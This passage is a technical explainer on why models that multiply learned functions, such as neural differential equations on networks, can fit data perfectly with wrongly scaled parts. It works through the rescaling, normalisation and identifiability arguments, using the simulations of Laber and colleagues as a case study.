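# Why a Model That Predicts Well Can Have the Wrong Parts: Non-identifiability of Products of Learned Functions

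## How a product hides its factors

A model is non-identifiable when different settings of its parts give the same predictions, so no amount of data can single out the right setting. This often happens because many models multiply two learned quantities. A model of gene regulation may multiply the sensitivity of one gene by the signal arriving from another, and the attention layers of a language model, which mix information between words, multiply a vector called a query by a vector called a key. The data then determine at most the product. If one quantity is three times too large and the other three times too small, the model predicts exactly as well as one with the correct parts.

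This matters because people interpret the parts of such models as well as using the models to predict. Loman and Baker (2025), in *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, raise the problem for models in which a small neural network replaces an unknown term of a differential equation. They ask when the recovered function gives insight into an unknown process and when it is merely one of many possible explanations of the data.

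### What fitting determines

Fitting a model means choosing its adjustable numbers, called parameters, so that its predictions come close to the observations. A loss function measures how close they are. The loss is usually computed in two steps. The model computes a prediction from the parameters and the input, and a cost function then compares that prediction with the recorded value. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes this set-up for neural networks. The parameters affect the cost only through the prediction, so two parameter settings that predict the same values have the same loss, whatever the cost function.

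Suppose an outcome depends on two inputs $x$ and $y$ through the product $a(x)b(y)$. The functions $a$ and $b$ are *factors*, which are learned functions, vectors or matrices that a model multiplies together. Their product is an *interaction term*, a part of a model in which the effect of one input depends on another. If someone simulates data with $a(x) = 1 + x$ and $b(y) = 2y$, raising $x$ by one adds 2 to the outcome when $y = 1$ and 6 when $y = 3$. The functions or parameters that generated the data are the *ground truth*, and people know them exactly only in simulations. Now suppose that training returns $\hat a(x) = 3(1+x)$ and $\hat b(y) = \tfrac{2}{3}y$.

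| $x$ | $y$ | True $a$ | True $b$ | Learned $\hat a$ | Learned $\hat b$ | Product, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2/3 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 15 | 2 | 30 |

The learned $\hat a$ is three times its true value everywhere and $\hat b$ is one third of its true value, so the errors cancel in the product and the prediction error is zero. Testing on fresh data would not reveal these errors, because the learned model and the true one agree on every input.

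Alsammani (2026), in *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia*, gives the same example in its simplest form. A quantity decays at a rate $pq$, so its value at time $t$ is its starting value times $e^{-pqt}$. The pairs $(2, 3)$ and $(6, 1)$ for $(p, q)$ both give a rate of 6, so they produce identical curves, and no experiment that measures only this quantity can distinguish them. Alsammani adds that attaching a neural network to a mechanistic model does not remove this kind of ambiguity.

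A product can also arise when the equations do not show one. Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models*, consider two variables that influence each other linearly, only one of which can be measured. Eliminating the unmeasured variable leaves an equation in which the two coupling strengths appear only as a product. If the decay rate of the unmeasured variable is known from another source, the data determine this product but neither coupling alone. This is because the units of the unmeasured variable are arbitrary, and changing them makes one coupling larger and the other smaller.

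### The freedom is a single constant

In the example, the two models differed by a factor of three. If every value of $x$ occurs together with every value of $y$, a learned pair of functions with the right product must also have the right shapes.

Suppose that $a(x)b(y) = \hat a(x)\hat b(y)$ for every $x$ in some range and every $y$ in some range, and that none of the functions is zero there. Dividing both sides by $a(x)\hat b(y)$ gives

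$$\frac{b(y)}{\hat b(y)} = \frac{\hat a(x)}{a(x)}.$$

The left side does not depend on $x$, so if $y$ is held fixed while $x$ varies, the right side cannot change either. Both sides therefore equal one constant $c$, which gives $\hat a = c\,a$ and $\hat b = b/c$. Physicists use the same step, called separation of variables, to solve certain partial differential equations. *On Separation of Variables* gives the result for any number of factors: they are unique up to constant multipliers whose product is one. Three factors therefore leave two free constants, and $n$ factors leave $n-1$.

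The argument needs only one pair $(x_0, y_0)$ with a nonzero product, not factors that are nonzero everywhere, so it still applies to $2y$, which is zero at $y = 0$. Setting $y = y_0$ in the original equation gives $\hat a(x) = c\,a(x)$ for every $x$, with $c = b(y_0)/\hat b(y_0)$, and setting $x = x_0$ gives $\hat b(y) = b(y)/c$ for every $y$. The argument therefore uses data from a range of $x$ values at $y_0$ and a range of $y$ values at $x_0$.

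The constant $c$ can be negative. With $c = -3$, the learned pair is $-3(1+x)$ and $-\tfrac{2}{3}y$, so a response that rises with $x$ appears to fall. Outside knowledge often settles the sign, for instance when a factor is a concentration or a rate and must be positive, but a sign restriction leaves the size of $c$ undetermined. Loman and colleagues describe a similar case in a model of a gene that activates itself, where the data determine the square of a parameter $K$ but not its sign, and requiring $K > 0$ fixes the sign.

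### A local test for free directions

Real models have thousands of parameters or more, too many to inspect for hidden constants. An easier test is to check how small steps in the parameters change the product. The gradient of $ab$, its slopes with respect to $a$ and $b$, is $(b, a)$, so a small step $(\delta_a, \delta_b)$ changes the product by $b\,\delta_a + a\,\delta_b$ to first order. For a step along $(a, -b)$, this change is $ba - ab = 0$. For example, raising $a$ by 1% and lowering $b$ by 1% multiplies the product by $1.01 \times 0.99 = 0.9999$, a change of one part in ten thousand, and smaller steps change it even less. The product stays exactly the same along the curve on which $ab$ is constant, and $(a, -b)$ is tangent to that curve.

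Statisticians apply the test through the *Fisher information matrix*, whose entry for a pair of parameters is the average product of the slopes of the data's log-probability in those two parameters. It measures how sharply the distribution of the data responds to a small change. For one measurement of $ab$ with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, it is

$$G = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab \\ ab & a^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G\begin{pmatrix} a \\ -b \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

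A *null direction* is a direction that the matrix sends to zero, so it has eigenvalue zero. At $x = y = 1$ the true factors are both 2, and the eigenvalues are $0$ and $8/\sigma^2$. In the learned model the factors at the same point are 6 and 2/3, and the eigenvalues are $0$ and about $36.4/\sigma^2$. The rescaling leaves the zero eigenvalue unchanged but more than quadruples the other, even though the two models are equivalent, so it is unwise to treat the size of the nonzero eigenvalue as a fact about the system.

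With more data, the number of zero eigenvalues also shows how many constants can be chosen independently. Suppose $x$ and $y$ take two values each, so there are four unknown factor values. If all four combinations of $x$ and $y$ occur in the data, the matrix has one zero eigenvalue, which corresponds to the single constant $c$. If only $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$ occur, it has two, because each pair can have its own constant.

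*A Differentiable Covariance Calculus for Linear Gaussian Bayesian Networks* (Wadayama, 2026) gives a statistical example in which a hidden variable with standard deviation $\sigma$ drives two observed variables with strengths $a$ and $b$. Doubling $\sigma$ and halving both strengths leaves the observed distribution unchanged, so data can recover $a\sigma$ and $b\sigma$ but not $\sigma$, $a$ or $b$ separately. No unbiased estimator has finite variance along this null direction. Wadayama distinguishes eigenvalues that are exactly zero, which mark directions the data don't constrain at all, from small positive ones, which mark directions the data constrain weakly and where standard errors are large. Because of rounding error, telling them apart on a computer can take some judgement.

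The test can be wrong in two ways because it is local. No sequence of small steps that leave the product unchanged leads from $(a, b)$ to $(-a, -b)$, so the test misses that both signs can be flipped. At $a = b = 0$ the gradient is zero, so every direction looks free, even though raising both factors together changes the product. A zero eigenvalue is a good reason to look for a freedom, but confirming it takes algebra.

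### Terms for comparing equivalent models

A quantity is *identifiable* if a model's predictions on the data distribution, given unlimited data, determine it uniquely. In the example, the product $a(x)b(y)$ is identifiable but the factor $a(x)$ is not. A *gauge freedom* is a set of changes to a model's components that leaves every prediction the same. The simplest kind is *scale freedom*, which means multiplying one factor by $c$ and dividing another by $c$. *Symmetry, gauge freedoms, and the interpretability of sequence-function relationships* (Posfai, McCandlish and Kinney, 2025) traces the term "gauge" to physical theories such as electromagnetism, where physicists write the equations in terms of a potential that they can neither measure directly nor determine uniquely from the state of the system. They accept this redundancy because it makes the equations simpler.

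*Normalisation*, or gauge fixing, is a rule that picks one member of each set of equivalent models. Suppose the rule requires the first factor to average 1 over $x$ between 0 and 1. The true $a = 1 + x$ averages 1.5, so the rule divides it by 1.5 and multiplies $b$ by 1.5, which gives $(1+x)/1.5$ and $3y$. The learned $\hat a$ averages 4.5, and the rule gives the same two factors, which removes the 200% error. A unit-norm rule, which sets the root-mean-square size of a factor to 1, would also remove the difference in scale but would not determine the sign. Normalisation is often routine in current work. For example, *Joint Discovery of Graph Structure and Dynamics in Stochastic Interacting Particle Systems* (2026) normalises the rows of a learned interaction matrix to remove what it calls the trivial rescaling freedom between that matrix and the learned functions.

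The normalisation rule is a convention, and the parameter values depend on which rule is chosen. *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* (Posfai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows this by writing a model of how strongly a bacterial protein binds to DNA under three different rules. The contribution of each DNA letter at each position changes with the rule, but the difference between two letters at the same position stays the same. The paper also warns against confusing normalisation with a penalty on large parameters during training. Such a penalty also picks out one member of each equivalent set, but unlike normalisation, it changes the predictions.

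Setting a parameter to one by convention is also different from measuring it to be one. In *Structural functional identifiability of unknown differential equation observation maps*, Loman, Browning and Baker (2026) study a substance that is produced at a constant rate, decays, and is measured by an instrument with an unknown response curve. If the production rate is unknown, the data determine the decay rate, but they determine the production rate and the response curve only up to a rescaling. Everything becomes identifiable if an experimenter knows that the production rate is one. Setting it to one for convenience gives the same curve, but in arbitrary units.

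*Alignment* means fitting a permitted transformation that brings a learned component as close as possible to a reference before comparing them. Here that means finding the constant that best matches $\hat a$ to $a$, which is 3, then dividing $\hat a$ by 3 and multiplying $\hat b$ by 3. Rescaling both factors is permitted only if the two constants multiply to one, so that the predictions stay the same. Suppose the learned pair had been $3(1+x)$ and $y$, so that every prediction was 50% too high. Someone who rescaled the factors separately, by $1/3$ and $2$, would match both perfectly and miss the error, because those constants multiply to $2/3$.

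Some questions need neither procedure because they concern an *invariant quantity*, which has the same value in every equivalent model. Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, defines invariant quantities as those that depend only on the distribution a model predicts, and illustrates them with an equal mixture of two bell curves centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. Exchanging $\mu$ and $-\mu$ gives the same mixture, so $\mu$ is not invariant, but its absolute value is. In the product example, the ratio $a(1)/a(0)$ equals 2 in both models, so we can safely say that the response doubles between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. The slope of $a$ is not invariant, since it is 1 in one model and 3 in the other. Whether $a$ exceeds $b$ at a given point is not invariant either, because at $x = y = 1$ the true factors are equal while the learned ones differ by a factor of nine.

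### Three reasons for a mismatch

A learned factor may differ from the ground truth because of a free transformation, too little variety in the data, or ordinary estimation error, and these causes require largely different remedies. The literature on identifiability usually distinguishes only between *structural* identifiability, which concerns perfect and unlimited measurements, and *practical* identifiability, which concerns the finite and noisy data that people have. Lack of variety and noise are both practical problems, but they should be separated because more samples of the same kind reduce noise without adding variety.

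Better data cannot remove a free transformation. Loman and Baker simulated a substance that promotes its own production and decays at a constant rate $d$, and replaced the production function with a small neural network. The fits were as good as those of the correct model, yet the recovered functions and decay rates varied widely, because adding a straight line of matching slope to the production function cancels any increase in $d$. The production and decay terms are added rather than multiplied, but as with a product, the model can fit well with the wrong parts. Collecting more of the same measurements would not have helped, but requiring the production function to level off at high concentrations would have.

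Too little variety is a problem with the *support* of the data, the region of input combinations that occur. If $y$ always equals $x$, for instance, the separation argument fails, and multiplying one factor by a function that is never zero while dividing the other by the same function leaves the product unchanged on the data. New combinations of inputs would remove this freedom.

The remaining error is estimation error, caused by noise, small samples, and training runs that stop short of the best fit. In a second simulation, Loman and Baker used a structurally identifiable two-species system. With measurements of only one species, the recovered functions again varied widely, but this time denser and much less noisy measurements of that species were enough to recover the function.

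To tell these cases apart, researchers can fix one parameter at a series of values, refit all the others each time, and plot the best fit. A flat curve indicates a structural freedom, a broad plateau indicates weak data, and a sharp peak indicates a well-determined value. Researchers can also train many times from different starting points and compare the learned functions rather than the network weights, because different weights can encode the same function. Wide scatter among good fits is direct evidence of ambiguity. Agreement is weaker evidence of a unique answer, as Loman and Baker caution, because training may never reach the alternatives. For a product, runs that start at similar scales may well end at similar scales and agree on a wrong value of $c$.

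A learned factor can differ from the true one for several reasons at once. Suppose the learned pair is $3.1(1+x)$ and $\tfrac{2}{3}y$. Then $\hat a$ is 210% larger than the true $a$, but the predictions are only 3.3% too high, which is the real error. If the convention is that $a$ averages one, the normalised $\hat a$ is exactly right and the whole 3.3% appears in $\hat b$. If the convention applies to $b$ instead, the error moves to $\hat a$. The data establish that the product is 3.3% too large, but the convention determines which factor that error is assigned to.

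## Neural differential equations on networks: rescaling before comparing

Many natural systems consist of similar units that influence each other along the links of a network, such as people who infect their contacts or genes that regulate other genes. To model such a system, researchers give each unit, or node, a state $x_i(t)$ and write an equation for how fast that state changes. Barzel and Barabási (2013), in *Universality in network dynamics*, used an equation with two parts: the *self-dynamics*, which depends only on the node's own state, and a sum of pairwise influences from its neighbours. They concentrated on systems in which each pairwise influence is a function of the node's own state times a function of the neighbour's state. Researchers sometimes call the result the Barabási-Barzel form:

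$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = f(x_i) + \sum_j h_{\text{ego}}(x_i)\,A_{ij}\,h_{\text{alt}}(x_j).$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is 1 if a link joins nodes $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise. The equation describes one node, the "ego", whose neighbours are its "alters". The function $h_{\text{ego}}$ describes how strongly a node responds in its current state, and $h_{\text{alt}}$ describes the signal from a neighbour. Because the interaction term is their product, doubling $h_{\text{ego}}$ and halving $h_{\text{alt}}$ leaves every rate unchanged.

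Laber, Eliassi-Rad and Klein (2026), in *When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?*, replaced $f$, $h_{\text{ego}}$ and $h_{\text{alt}}$ with three small neural networks and trained them on simulated data. A differential equation with neural networks on its right-hand side is called a *neural ordinary differential equation*, or neural ODE. Each of the three neural networks takes one number and returns one number, and together they have 25,542 parameters. A numerical solver predicts the states of all nodes by starting from their initial states and following the equation forward in time. Training adjusts the parameters until the predicted states match the simulated ones.

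### Five systems with known parts

Laber and colleagues simulated five systems. With their parameter values filled in, the true functions are as follows.

| System | $f(x)$ | $h_{\text{ego}}(x)$ | $h_{\text{alt}}(x)$ | Initial states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic (susceptible-infected-susceptible, SIS) | $-x$ | $1-x$ | $1.2x$ | 0 to 0.5 |
| Chemical reactions (mass-action kinetics, MAK) | $2-2x$ | $-x$ | $x$ | 0 to 1 |
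| Gene regulation (Michaelis-Menten, MM) | $-x^2$ | $1$ | $\sqrt{x}/(1+\sqrt{x})$ | 0 to 5 |
| Population dynamics (birth-death, BD) | $-0.5x^2$ | $1$ | $\sqrt{x}$ | 0 to 10 |
| Neuronal dynamics (ND) | $0.5\tanh x-4x$ | $1$ | $\tanh x$ | 0 to 5 |

In the epidemic model, $x$ is the probability that a person is infected. People recover at rate 1, and an infected neighbour infects a healthy person at rate 1.2. The factor $1-x$ is the probability that the person is healthy.

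Even these true factors depend on a convention. Laber and colleagues put the infection rate of 1.2 into the neighbour's function, whereas Barzel and Barabási listed the corresponding rate with the function of the node's own state. The equation is the same either way, but a healthy person's true response is 1 under the first convention and 1.2 under the second. The minus sign in the chemical model could also go with either factor. A learned $h_{\text{ego}}$ of 1.2 at $x=0$ can therefore be judged right or wrong only together with the learned function for the neighbour.

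*Constructing minimal models for complex system dynamics* (Barzel, Liu and Barabási, 2015) describes systems of this form as uniquely characterised by their three functions. The functions do determine the dynamics, but different sets of functions can produce the same dynamics. The paper's method mostly avoids this problem because it aims to recover only the powers of $x$ in each function, which rescaling leaves unchanged. Rescaling does change the coefficients, but the method does not try to distinguish $x^2$ from $2x^2$, for example.

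### Training on 64 nodes and testing on 8,192

For each system, Laber and colleagues trained separate models on five types of random network, each with 64 nodes and an average of ten neighbours per node. The network types differed in how unevenly the links were spread and in how often two neighbours of a node were also neighbours of each other. A node's *degree* is its number of neighbours, and nodes with a very high degree are *hubs*. They ran 256 simulations of 256 time points each, drawing every node's starting state independently at random.

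The trained models predicted well on new networks of 64 nodes. When Laber and colleagues tested them on networks of up to 8,192 nodes, their accuracy depended mainly on how uneven the node degrees were. On the most even networks, the error barely grew with size for any system. At intermediate unevenness, the epidemic and chemical models stayed accurate, but the other three did not. On the most uneven networks, the error grew with size for every system except the epidemic.

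Their explanation is that hub states leave the range that the training data covered. In the gene and population models, a node's resting state grows roughly with the square root of its degree, and in the neuronal model it grows in proportion to degree. In the epidemic model it cannot exceed 1, and in the chemical model it falls towards zero as degree increases. Larger uneven networks have larger hubs, so a model trained on 64 nodes must extrapolate in the first three systems but much less in the other two.

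Scale freedom does not contribute to these failures, because it leaves the rates unchanged on networks of every size. It also does not affect the other quantities Laber and colleagues measured. They compared the resting states of the learned and true systems, and checked whether those states were stable by computing how each node's rate responds to small changes in every node's state. Each term in that calculation contains either $f$ alone or a product of one factor with the other factor or its slope, so the constant cancels.

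### How the curves were rescaled

The constant does matter when someone plots the learned functions next to the true ones, which Laber and colleagues do in an appendix. They point out there that even a perfectly fitted model need not have the true factors, and they align each learned pair with the truth before plotting it. Writing $\hat h$ for a learned function, the procedure is:

1. Take 1,000 equally spaced values of $x$ across the interval of initial states.
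2. For a trial number $\phi$, divide the learned $\hat h_{\text{ego}}$ by $\phi$ and multiply the learned $\hat h_{\text{alt}}$ by $\phi$.
3. At each value of $x$, compute the relative error of both rescaled functions, square the errors and add everything up.
4. Search for the $\phi$ that makes this sum smallest, and plot $\hat h_{\text{ego}}/\phi$ and $\phi\,\hat h_{\text{alt}}$ against the true curves.

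As a formula, the chosen value is

$$\phi^\star=\underset{\phi\neq 0}{\arg\min}\;\sum_{x}\left[\left(\frac{\hat h_{\text{ego}}(x)/\phi-h_{\text{ego}}(x)}{h_{\text{ego}}(x)}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\phi\,\hat h_{\text{alt}}(x)-h_{\text{alt}}(x)}{h_{\text{alt}}(x)}\right)^2\right].$$

They use Brent's method for the search, a standard way to minimise a function of one variable without computing slopes. It repeatedly shrinks an interval that contains the minimum. Where possible, it fits a parabola through recent points and moves to the parabola's lowest point. Otherwise, it subdivides the interval, which is slower but safe.

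This is a permitted alignment, because the product stays as it was.

Suppose that the learned $\hat h_{\text{ego}}$ is 2 times the truth everywhere and the learned $\hat h_{\text{alt}}$ is 0.55 times the truth. The product is then 1.1 times the truth, a real error of 10%. After rescaling, the two functions are $u = 2/\phi$ and $v = 0.55\phi$ times the truth, and $uv = 1.1$ whatever $\phi$ is. The quantity to minimise at each point is

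$$(u-1)^2+(v-1)^2=(u+v)^2-2(u+v)+2-2uv.$$

With $uv$ fixed, the expression depends only on the sum $u+v$ and grows with it once the sum exceeds 1. Two positive numbers with a product of 1.1 have the smallest sum when they are equal, so the best choice is $u=v=\sqrt{1.1}\approx 1.049$. This gives $\phi = 2/\sqrt{1.1}\approx 1.907$.

| | Learned, relative to truth | After rescaling with $\phi = 1.907$ |
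|---|---|---|
| $h_{\text{ego}}$ | 2.00 | 1.049 |
| $h_{\text{alt}}$ | 0.55 | 1.049 |
| Product | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The plots would show two curves, each about 5% too high. The even split comes from the fitting rule, so it is not evidence that training got both functions slightly wrong. The split is even whenever the learned product is a constant multiple of the true one and the multiple is at least a quarter. An uneven split gives the smallest sum of squares when the multiple is below a quarter.

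The scaling factor $\phi$ can also be negative. In the chemical model the true factors are $-x$ and $x$, but training could just as well return $2x$ and $-0.5x$. Rescaling with $\phi=-2$ recovers the true factors exactly. The sum of squares becomes infinite as $\phi$ approaches zero, so it has one minimum for positive $\phi$ and another for negative $\phi$. The search should cover both.

### Where the rescaled curves still differ

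After rescaling, the learned and true curves agree well for most systems, and most remaining differences are at the ends of the plotted range. On the most uneven networks, Laber and colleagues saw slight deviations at both ends for the gene model and at small $x$ for the population model. When a node's neighbours were often linked to each other, the learned $h_{\text{alt}}$ of the gene and neuronal models was somewhat less accurate at small $x$. Adding noise to the training data had little effect, except that it slightly increased the mismatch in $h_{\text{alt}}$ for the epidemic model. On the more even networks, the main mismatch was in the gene model, where the learned $h_{\text{ego}}$ drifted away from its true constant value of 1 at large $x$.

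That last exception is probably due to sparse data. In the gene model, a node with ten neighbours settles at a state of about 2.5. If it starts at 5, it falls below 3 in roughly a quarter of the simulated time, so the training data contain few states near 5. A node needs about forty neighbours to stay near 5, and such hubs are common only in the uneven networks. More simulations that start from high states should help, but no amount of data would help identify the scale.

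Laber and colleagues stress that they rescale the functions only for these plots and not in their quantitative analyses. Their main results therefore do not depend on the choice of $\phi$, since the errors they report concern predicted states and resting states, which are the same for every rescaled version of a model. However, they show the agreement between the factors only visually and do not measure it. A reader who needed the height of $h_{\text{ego}}$ could not rely on a percentage error computed after rescaling, because the procedure picks $\phi$ to make that error small.

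### Why one constant is enough

Laber and colleagues state that in a perfectly fitted model, the learned product $\hat h_{\text{ego}}(x)\,\hat h_{\text{alt}}(x)$ must equal the true product $h_{\text{ego}}(x)\,h_{\text{alt}}(x)$, with both factors evaluated at the same $x$. If this were the only constraint, rescaling by one number $\phi$ would not be enough to recover the true factors, because one learned factor could be the true one multiplied by any function of $x$ that is never zero, and the other could be the true one divided by that function.

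If this function is $1+x$ in the epidemic model, the altered factors are $(1-x)(1+x)$ and $1.2x/(1+x)$, and their product at any single $x$ is still $1.2x(1-x)$. But the equation multiplies the response of one node by the signal from another, and the two nodes are usually in different states.

| Own state $x_i$ | Neighbour's state $x_j$ | True influence | Altered influence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
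| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.252 | 0.252 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.540 | 0.396 | 27% too low |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.082 | 36% too high |

When $x_i$ and $x_j$ vary independently, the separation argument applies and leaves only a constant undetermined. The simulations come close to this condition. Each training network has about 320 two-way links, so 256 random starts give roughly 160,000 pairs of independently drawn states before the nodes have had time to influence each other.

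The appendix also warns that opposite deviations in the two learned functions might cancel in the predictions, which depend on their product. Constant deviations, which $\phi$ removes, can do this, but deviations that change with $x$ cancel only in special circumstances, such as when linked nodes are always in nearly the same state and the data cover only the first row of the table. Gated time-series models have a similar problem when their inputs move together. For example, the method in *Autonomous inference of complex network dynamics from incomplete and noisy data* (2022) for recovering self-dynamics and interactions became less accurate as the nodes of a simulated network synchronised, although it still found the true equation when synchronisation was high.

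Errors can also cancel within $h_{\text{alt}}$ alone. A node receives the sum of its neighbours' signals, so if the learned signal is too strong for neighbours in a low state and too weak for neighbours in a high state, the errors may roughly cancel in the sum. With hundreds of random starts, the mix of neighbours' states varies a lot, and for many starts the errors don't cancel. The error could go unnoticed if there are few starts or if nodes have very many neighbours, because the mix then hardly varies.

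### What the fit requires

The $\phi$ procedure requires a true curve to align with, which is available for simulations but not for measurements of real gene activity. Someone training the same model on real measurements could instead normalise the learned functions, for example by requiring $h_{\text{alt}}$ to average 1 over the observed states, and then compare them between training runs or data sets. That would show whether the shapes are reproducible, but not whether they are right.

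The true functions must also not be zero or close to it, because the formula divides by them. All five true $h_{\text{alt}}$ functions are zero at $x=0$, where the interval starts, and so is $h_{\text{ego}}$ in the chemical model. As written, the sum is undefined at that point, so a computation has to leave it out. Even then, tiny absolute errors at points just above zero produce huge relative errors.

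For example, suppose that in the epidemic model the learned $\hat h_{\text{ego}}$ is exactly right and the learned $\hat h_{\text{alt}}$ is $1.2x+0.01$, which is too high by 0.01. This error is less than 2% of the largest value that $h_{\text{alt}}$ reaches on the interval. But with the point at zero left out, the first grid point is at about $x=0.0005$, where the true value is 0.0006 and the relative error is more than 1,600%. The best $\phi$ for the whole grid is then about 0.83 instead of 1. In the plots, the perfectly learned $h_{\text{ego}}$ would appear 20% too high, and $h_{\text{alt}}$ would appear about 15% too low at the upper end of the interval. Dividing the error by the average size of each function, or leaving out a small region around zero, could avoid this.

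The fitted $\phi$ also depends on the interval unless the learned functions are exact multiples of the true ones, because it is a compromise over the chosen points. For the epidemic, the procedure uses states from 0 to 0.5 because the simulations start in that range. But a network in which everyone has ten neighbours settles at an infection probability of $11/12$, or about 0.92, so a large share of the training data lies outside the interval. For the other four systems, a node with ten neighbours settles inside the interval.

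### An exchange between self-dynamics and interaction

On some networks, an offset in $h_{\text{alt}}$, like the 0.01 in the last example, need not cause any prediction error. The following derivation uses only the Barabási-Barzel form.

Add a constant $c$ to $h_{\text{alt}}$. A node with $k_i$ neighbours then receives $k_i$ extra contributions of $c$, and its rate of change rises by $c\,k_i\,h_{\text{ego}}(x_i)$. This extra term depends only on the node's own state and its degree. If every node has the same degree $k$, it is a function of the node's own state alone, so the self-dynamics can absorb it:

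$$h_{\text{alt}}\to h_{\text{alt}}+c,\qquad f\to f-c\,k\,h_{\text{ego}}.$$

All predictions stay the same. No value of $\phi$ can undo this change, because $\phi$ multiplies $h_{\text{alt}}$ and does not touch $f$.

The exchange can completely change the apparent mechanism. In the epidemic model with ten neighbours per person, take $c=0.1$. The neighbour's signal becomes $1.2x+0.1$, and the self-dynamics becomes $-x-(1-x)=-1$. In the true model, people recover in proportion to their infection level, and only infected neighbours transmit the disease. In the exchanged model, infection declines at a constant rate regardless of its level, and healthy neighbours also transmit the disease. On this network, nobody could distinguish the two models from data, however precise.

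When nodes have different degrees, the two models no longer predict the same rates. If the exchange uses $k=10$ but a node has $k_i$ neighbours, the node's rate is wrong by $c(k_i-10)\,h_{\text{ego}}(x_i)$. The table below shows this error for a person with infection probability 0.2 whose neighbours average 0.3.

| Number of neighbours | True rate of change | Exchanged model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.376 | −0.264 |
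| 10 | 2.68 | 2.68 |
| 50 | 14.20 | 17.40 |

With two neighbours, the exchanged model even predicts the wrong direction. So a model trained only on a network whose nodes all have the same degree could fit perfectly and then fail on a different network.

The scale and this exchange are the only freedoms, provided that the states of a node and its neighbours vary independently. To see why, change the state of one neighbour from $y$ to $y'$ and leave everything else alone. The rate changes by $h_{\text{ego}}(x)\,[h_{\text{alt}}(y)-h_{\text{alt}}(y')]$, in which $f$ no longer appears. Two models that predict the same rates must agree on this product, and the separation argument then fixes $h_{\text{ego}}$ and the differences in $h_{\text{alt}}$ up to one constant multiplier. Differences determine a function up to an added constant, which is $c$, and $f$ has to compensate for it. If the network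 has nodes of two different degrees, $f$ would need to compensate by two different amounts at once, which is possible only for $c=0$. (The argument assumes that $h_{\text{alt}}$ is not constant and $h_{\text{ego}}$ is not zero everywhere.)

This supports Laber and colleagues' use of a single number $\phi$, since all their training networks have unequal degrees. Even in the type with the most similar degrees, where the average is ten, the random construction gives some nodes an expected degree of only about 6.6 and others much more than ten. Because the degrees are unequal, the learned $f$ can also be compared with the true $f$ without adjustment, which is how they plot it. For a network with equal degrees, the comparison would first need a rule for choosing $c$. A natural one is $h_{\text{alt}}(0)=0$, which holds in all five systems and means that a neighbour in state zero has no influence.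 An experimenter who can cut a node off from its neighbours can instead observe $f$ directly, because an isolated node has degree zero.

Unequal degrees help only because every node has the same $f$. Panaggio, Ciocanel and colleagues (2019), in *Model reconstruction from temporal data for coupled oscillator networks*, studied oscillators that each have their own natural frequency and speed up or slow down depending on the phases of their neighbours. A constant in the coupling function changes each oscillator's speed by an amount proportional to its number of neighbours, and a change in its natural frequency can offset this however many neighbours it has. They therefore set the constant to zero by convention. They also note that the overall coupling strength appears only in products with the coefficients of the coupling function, so these cannot be determined separately from the data either.

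The same two freedoms appear in *Single-Snapshot Inference of Network Couplings from Universal Dynamics at Relative Equilibrium* (2026), which infers coupling strengths from one observation of a system whose units all move at a common, unobserved velocity. The data determine the couplings only up to a common factor, and each unit's bias only up to that factor and an added shift. Before measuring its errors, the paper normalises both the estimates and the true values. It also subtracts the common velocity from the true biases, because no estimate could have recovered that velocity.

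A model can also misattribute effects between a unit and its neighbours when the exchange is not exact, if the self-dynamics is flexible enough. *Identifying interactions across brain areas while accounting for individual-neuron dynamics* (2025) shows this with simulated neurons whose firing depends on their own dynamics and a coupling to another brain area. The model was made more flexible by raising the number of curve pieces for a neuron's own dynamics from 10 to 50, removing the penalty on rough curves and adding hidden variables for each trial. It still predicted the total firing rate closely, but it attributed much of the coupling's effect to the neuron's own dynamics. The paper's remedy is to require the neuron's own dynamics to be smooth, which works to the extent that the dynamics of real neurons are smooth.

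### When only resting states are available

Laber and colleagues trained on full trajectories, but many data sets contain only resting states, in which nothing changes any more. These leave a larger freedom. At rest, each node satisfies

$$f(x_i)+h_{\text{ego}}(x_i)\sum_j A_{ij}\,h_{\text{alt}}(x_j)=0.$$

Multiplying both $f$ and $h_{\text{ego}}$ by the same positive function of $x_i$ leaves this equation true. The altered system moves at a different speed but has the same resting states, so these constrain only the ratio of $f$ to $h_{\text{ego}}$. Correct resting states alone are therefore weak evidence that a learned model's parts are right.

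Degree matters here too. If all nodes have degree $k$ and rest at the same state $x$, the condition becomes $f(x)+k\,h_{\text{ego}}(x)\,h_{\text{alt}}(x)=0$, which is a single equation however many nodes there are. Determining several parameters therefore requires several degrees. *Efficient parameter inference in networked dynamical systems via steady states* (2025) uses this idea to show that resting states can identify the parameters of ecological and gene-regulation models whose form is already known. The network is made of separate blocks; nodes within a block share the same degree, which differs between blocks. The ecological model requires more than five blocks.

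The freedom is harder to remove when the form of the functions is unknown. Barzel and colleagues applied their method to measurements of how 6,222 yeast genes responded to 55 genetic perturbations. The data had no time resolution, and the method left the function of the node's own state, the counterpart of $h_{\text{ego}}$, completely arbitrary. The method determined that the neighbour's function followed a power of $x$ and did not level off. This suggested that the dominant process was proteins binding to each other, rather than genes switching each other on and off. The own-state function was also arbitrary at first in a second data set, which recorded messages between 1,899 users of an online service. Barzel and colleagues narrowed it down by assuming that a user with no contacts becomes inactive, and by measuring how the number of incoming messages grows with a user's activity. From that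 measurement, they found that the own-state function had a leading power of 0.46.

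## Recovering a wiring diagram: connection weights times a response function

Laber and colleagues trained their models on networks whose links they already knew. Neuroscientists often want to discover the links. They can record the activity of thousands of neurons at once, but they rarely know how strongly one neuron influences another. Many models describe this influence as a connection weight $W_{ij}$ times a response function $\psi(x_j)$ of the sending neuron's activity, so training has to find both factors.

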